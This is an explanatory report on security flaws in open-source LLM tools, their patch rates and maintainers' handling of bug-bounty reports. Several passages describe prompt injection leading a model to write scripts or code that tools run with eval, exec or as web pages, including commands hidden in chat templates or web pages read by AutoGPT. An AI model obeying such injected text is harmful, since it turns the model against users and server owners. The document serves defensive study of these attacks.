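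A model's output can be dangerous even when a program only displays it. In CVE-2024-1602, lollms-webui put a model's reply into a web page without sanitizing it. If prompt injection led the model to include a script in its reply, the script ran in the user's browser.

| Flaw | Origin of the dangerous text | What the program did with it |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, `get_secret()` | A changed setting | Ran it with `eval` |
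| lollms-webui, CVE-2024-4897 | A template in a model file | Rendered it without a sandbox |
| LlamaIndex, CVE-2024-4181 | Probably a model server's reply | Ran it with `eval` |
| LlamaIndex, CVE-2023-39662 | The model's output | Ran it with `exec` |
| LangChain, CVE-2024-8309 | The model's output | Ran it as a database query |
| lollms-webui, CVE-2024-1602 | The model's output | Displayed it as part of a web page |

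In the first version of their survey, Wang and colleagues attribute 28 of the 133 injection flaws, about a fifth, to trusting a model's output. The others are ordinary mistakes with standard fixes. To prevent the 28, developers have to assume that anyone whose text the model reads, including the author of a document or web page, can influence what it writes. Wang and colleagues warn that developers may rely too heavily on input filters and on the model's training to refuse malicious requests.

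### "It is meant to run code"

A maintainer can answer some of these reports by pointing out that the tool exists to run code. The lollms source reflects a version of this argument, since it blocks certain functions on a server that other machines can reach, with the message "This functionality is forbidden if the server is exposed". The maintainer evidently considered those functions acceptable for an owner working alone but too dangerous for anyone else. TorchServe's maintainers took a similar view of uploaded models that contain code, and updated their security documentation.

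The argument is sound when the person giving the instructions already controls the machine. An AutoGPT owner who asks the agent to delete a folder gains no new power, and neither does a `PandasQueryEngine` user who asks about their own spreadsheet on their own laptop. But if a company puts the same engine behind a Slack bot, every employee who can message the bot may be able to run commands on the company's server.

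This argument fails when the instructions come from someone other than the tool's owner or user. The owner of a lollms server did not ask to run the commands hidden in a model's chat template, and an AutoGPT user who opens a malicious web page has not given the agent a task. The argument also fails when a tool offers a restriction that does not work. An owner who gives AutoGPT a list of permitted commands has decided which code it may run, and may have connected it to valuable data because they trusted that list.

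AutoGPT can read text aloud, and on a Mac this feature had a flaw, CVE-2024-1880, that let an attacker inject shell commands. It scored 7.8. Running commands is part of what AutoGPT is for, but a user who asks it to read text aloud would not expect it to run that text as commands. AutoGPT's maintainers fixed this flaw and the two others in version 5.1.

The practical fix for tools that must run model-written code is to limit what that code can reach. A developer can run it in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and withhold the owner's API keys and access to the internal network. Prompt injection can still make the model write malicious code, but there will be little for that code to steal or damage.

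## How maintainers responded and how many flaws were fixed

AutoGPT's maintainers fixed three reported flaws in one release. How typical that was depends on the source used, because the two main sources give very different patch rates (the share of reported vulnerabilities for which a fix exists).

During 2024 Protect AI published regular roundups of huntr findings that showed whether each flaw had a fix. It marked all 72 entries in the May, July and September roundups as fixed (32 in May and 20 in each of the other two). In the first version of their survey, from February 2025, Wang and colleagues found fixes for only 300 of 529 flaws (56.7%).

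### Why the two counts differ

Selection is the most likely explanation. In Protect AI's first roundup, *November 2023 Vulnerability Report* (2023), only 9 of the 15 flaws had a fix when it came out, a much smaller share than in later roundups. Four of the six unfixed flaws were critical, and Protect AI could only advise restricting access to the application. The maintainers had had 45 days to write patches, according to Dark Reading, a security news site.

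Two months later, Protect AI's *January 2024 Vulnerability Report* (2024) listed eight flaws in MLflow, a tool for storing and tracking models. All eight had been fixed.

| Source | Flaws listed | Marked or found fixed | Patch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, November 2023 | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Protect AI, January 2024 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Protect AI, May 2024 | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| Protect AI, July 2024 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
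| Protect AI, September 2024 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues, February 2025 | 529 | 300 | 56.7% |

Protect AI said in its 2024 roundups that it worked with maintainers to release a fix before publication. It did not explain how it chose which flaws to include, but it had many to choose from. One of its executives told SecurityWeek that huntr received about three reports a week at its launch under Protect AI in August 2023, and later more than 15 a day. That is over 450 a month, and even if most were invalid, a roundup of 20 or 32 flaws covers a small part of them. If Protect AI held back flaws until they had a fix, every entry in the roundups would be marked fixed. Huntr could still publish individual reports without a fix, and Wang and colleagues collected those too.

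Both counts can therefore be right. If all 72 of Protect AI's entries were also in the survey, removing them would leave 228 fixes for 457 flaws, a patch rate of 50%. The real overlap is probably smaller, because the July roundup includes flaws in general Python libraries such as idna and zipp, and an AnythingLLM flaw that lets a bad upload shut down the server appears in both the May and July roundups with the same title and score.

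Timing explains little, because Wang and colleagues collected huntr reports up to 5 October 2024, by which time maintainers had had longer to fix the flaws in the May and July roundups. It matters mainly for flaws that huntr published shortly before that date, some of which maintainers may have fixed since.

How a fix is defined may explain more of the gap. Eight of the 32 entries in May cite a change to the source code instead of a numbered release, including six of the seven for AnythingLLM. Users who install numbered releases have to work out which one contains the fix. In July, nine of the 20 entries just recommend the latest version. Someone who looks for fixes in vulnerability databases can easily miss ones like these, as the conflicting records for Gradio's CVE-2024-4325 show.

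The survey's 56.7% is the better guide to what happened to reported flaws in general, though about a third of the flaws surveyed came from sources other than huntr. The revised paper still lists patch effectiveness as a research question in its methods section but omits the analysis of fixes, so the figures come only from the first version.

### Fixes that failed

Wang and colleagues judged 24 of the 300 fixes (8%) ineffective because they left the flaw, or a close variant of it, open to attack. These fixes led to 34 further vulnerabilities. Without those 24 fixes, at most 276 of the 529 flaws (52%) had a fix that the researchers did not judge ineffective. The number of sound fixes could be lower, because some of the remaining fixes may never have been tested for bypasses. However, the lollms maintainer closed several bypasses of earlier fixes in later releases.

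Path traversal accounts for 27 of the 58 flaws involved (the 24 originals and the 34 that followed). That is 47%, about twice its share of all flaws in the survey. The path filters that researchers bypassed in lollms and AnythingLLM fit this pattern.

MLflow had a similar series of fixes and bypasses. Version 2.9.2 fixed all eight flaws in the January 2024 roundup, including a bypass of a function that checks whether a path is safe. The next month Protect AI listed a bypass of an earlier patch for MLflow's file uploads, along with a flaw in how MLflow wrote files on Windows. By May there was another path traversal bypass, and owners needed version 2.12.1. Each entry was correctly marked as fixed, but an owner who had not upgraded since January was still exposed to the later flaws.

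A fix can also fail because of a flaw in a library it relies on. Developers use the Python library netaddr to test whether an address belongs to a private network, which is part of the usual defence against SSRF. According to Protect AI, its functions failed to recognise a private IPv4 address written inside an IPv6 address. A maintainer could therefore add the right check and still let an attacker through. Netaddr 0.10.0 corrected this.

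### Code changes, warnings and an audit

The maintainers of the main chat tools mostly responded by changing their code. *CVE-2024-6983* (2024), an entry in the security company Tenable's database, links to the source code change that addressed LocalAI's uploaded-backend flaw. AnythingLLM's developers made separate changes for at least six flaws in the May roundup. The lollms maintainer responded to Nhien Pham's report by removing the functions altogether, which eliminated a feature but meant that no later bypass could reach them.

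TorchServe's maintainers updated their security documentation to help users avoid running malicious code from uploaded models, according to Protect AI. TorchServe runs models built with the PyTorch library, and a model file can contain code. If an owner exposed the server to a network, a stranger could upload a model with malicious code, and TorchServe would run that code when it deployed the model.

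Anyscale responded in much the same way to reports of flaws in Ray, its tool for spreading AI work across many machines. The security firm Bishop Fox reported three flaws on 28 August 2023. Near the end of Bishop Fox's 90-day deadline, Protect AI revealed that it had already reported two of them. Anyscale replied with a blog post and added a warning to its documentation about exposing Ray without additional security controls.

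A warning is a reasonable response when a program is meant to run its owner's code, but it helps only owners who read it and doesn't protect a server that is already exposed. A safer default, such as refusing outside connections until the owner sets a password, would protect owners who never read the documentation.

Hugging Face, which develops Gradio, went further and hired Trail of Bits to audit Gradio 5. Bug bounty researchers report flaws one at a time, in whichever part of the program they happened to try, while auditors can look for the same mistake throughout the code. The address-checking library that Gradio's developers wrote after the audit is also a broader fix, because any part of the program that fetches an address can use it.

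Some maintainers do not answer reports, but a flaw may also remain unfixed because the maintainer rejected the report, answered with a warning, or tried to write a fix and failed.

### What maintainers thought of bug bounties

In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug...*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) first asked 51 maintainers who had confirmed flaws through huntr to list what they found good and bad about reviewing reports. They then asked 90 maintainers, some of whom had used other bounty programs, to rate the listed items on a five-point scale. Finally, they interviewed 17 of the first group for an average of 53 minutes.

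Most participants maintained general open-source software, not AI tools, because the researchers recruited from projects that had used huntr since July 2021, before it narrowed its scope to AI. They recruited only maintainers who had confirmed reports, so the study cannot show why others never replied.

From the 90 sets of ratings, the researchers estimated a score for each item, with the scores in each category adding up to 1. The chance that a maintainer prefers one item to another is the first item's score divided by the sum of the two:

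P(*j* preferred to *k*) = π*ⱼ* / (π*ⱼ* + π*ₖ*)

Private disclosure, in which a researcher tells the maintainer about a flaw before telling the public, was the most valued benefit, with a score of 0.155. Having many people examine the project came second, with 0.142. Under the model, these scores mean that private disclosure has only a 52% chance of being preferred to having many people examine the project, and a 72% chance of being preferred to networking, the lowest-ranked benefit (0.061).

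The worst problem was researchers who cared more about money or CVEs than about securing the software (0.141), followed by pressure to review reports quickly (0.113). One maintainer worried that a researcher who got no immediate reply might publish or exploit the flaw. Three of the 17 interviewees had seen someone disclose a flaw before they agreed to it.

Maintainers' unprompted answers would give a different ranking. Only four of the 51 listed private disclosure as a benefit, while 33 listed better security. Low-quality reports and spam were the most commonly listed problem, with 22 mentions, but came fifth in the ratings. Spam may be common but less harmful than researchers who demand an immediate answer. By 2026, AI-written reports had added to the load, and huntr gave the burden on maintainers as one reason for closing its open-source program.

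Eleven interviewees said researchers had overstated the severity of flaws, and seven had received reports of attacks that only an administrator could carry out. One pointed out that an administrator is unlikely to sabotage their own software. That objection is fair for a program with one owner but weaker for something like AnythingLLM, where a company may give manager accounts to people it would not trust with full control.

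The study also helps explain why some fixes fail. Of the 51 maintainers in the first survey, 38 had no security background and 29 had no sponsorship or public funding, so few could have paid for an audit like Gradio's. Seven interviewees found it hard to work out a correct fix, and one had removed part of the product's functionality because nothing else worked. Trouble writing tests for a fix ranked third among the problems (0.112), almost level with pressure to review. Without a test, a maintainer may not notice when a later change reopens the flaw.

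Researchers could help more with patches, since they know how the attack works. Seven interviewees complained that researchers stopped replying while the maintainer was still working on a patch. The feature maintainers most wanted bounty platforms to add was a way to ask security experts or other maintainers to review a report. Huntr already paid a bounty for supplying a fix, but its rules based that payment on the code change, not on whether the fix could later be bypassed.

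### From a released fix to an installed one

A fix protects a server only after its owner installs it. In the revised paper, Wang and colleagues estimated how many public servers were running vulnerable versions. They took 233 remotely exploitable flaws in 21 projects and worked out how to recognise each project's web pages. FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected services, returned 353,211 matches, of which 63,243 responded when the researchers contacted them. The researchers then compared each service's version with those listed as affected in public advisories.

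By this measure, 28,870 services, or 45.6%, had at least one remotely exploitable flaw. The paper counts a flaw once for each service it affects, which gives a total of 133,411, or an average of 4.6 per vulnerable service. It rates over 70% of these as high or critical.

Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify account for 91.6% of the vulnerable services, so the overall figure mostly describes those three. Ollama runs models on the owner's hardware, Open WebUI is a chat interface, and Dify is a tool for building LLM applications. Gradio and AnythingLLM did much better:

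| Project | Responding services | Vulnerable services | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76.2% |
| Ollama | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68.3% |
| Dify | 16,077 | 8,809 | 54.8% |
| Gradio | 5,150 | 454 | 8.8% |
| AnythingLLM | 1,344 | 49 | 3.6% |

The paper labels the vulnerable-services column as pairs of services and flaws, apparently by mistake. The column's total is 28,870, which matches the number of vulnerable services given in the text, not the 133,411 pairs.

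The share for AnythingLLM was low even though the researchers checked for 48 flaws in it, against six in Gradio. Owners of AnythingLLM installations may have upgraded promptly, or the researchers may have missed some older installations because they could not read the version number. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce errors in both directions.

The 8.8% figure for Gradio depends on which database supplied the affected versions. For example, version 4.30 is outside CISA's affected range for CVE-2024-4325 but inside the NVD's.

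An attacker also may not be able to exploit a vulnerable version, because the owner may have put the program behind a separate login or blocked the internal addresses that an SSRF attack needs. The comparison shows only whether a version is affected, so some of the 28,870 owners may have had no fixed version to install and would not be at fault for failing to upgrade.
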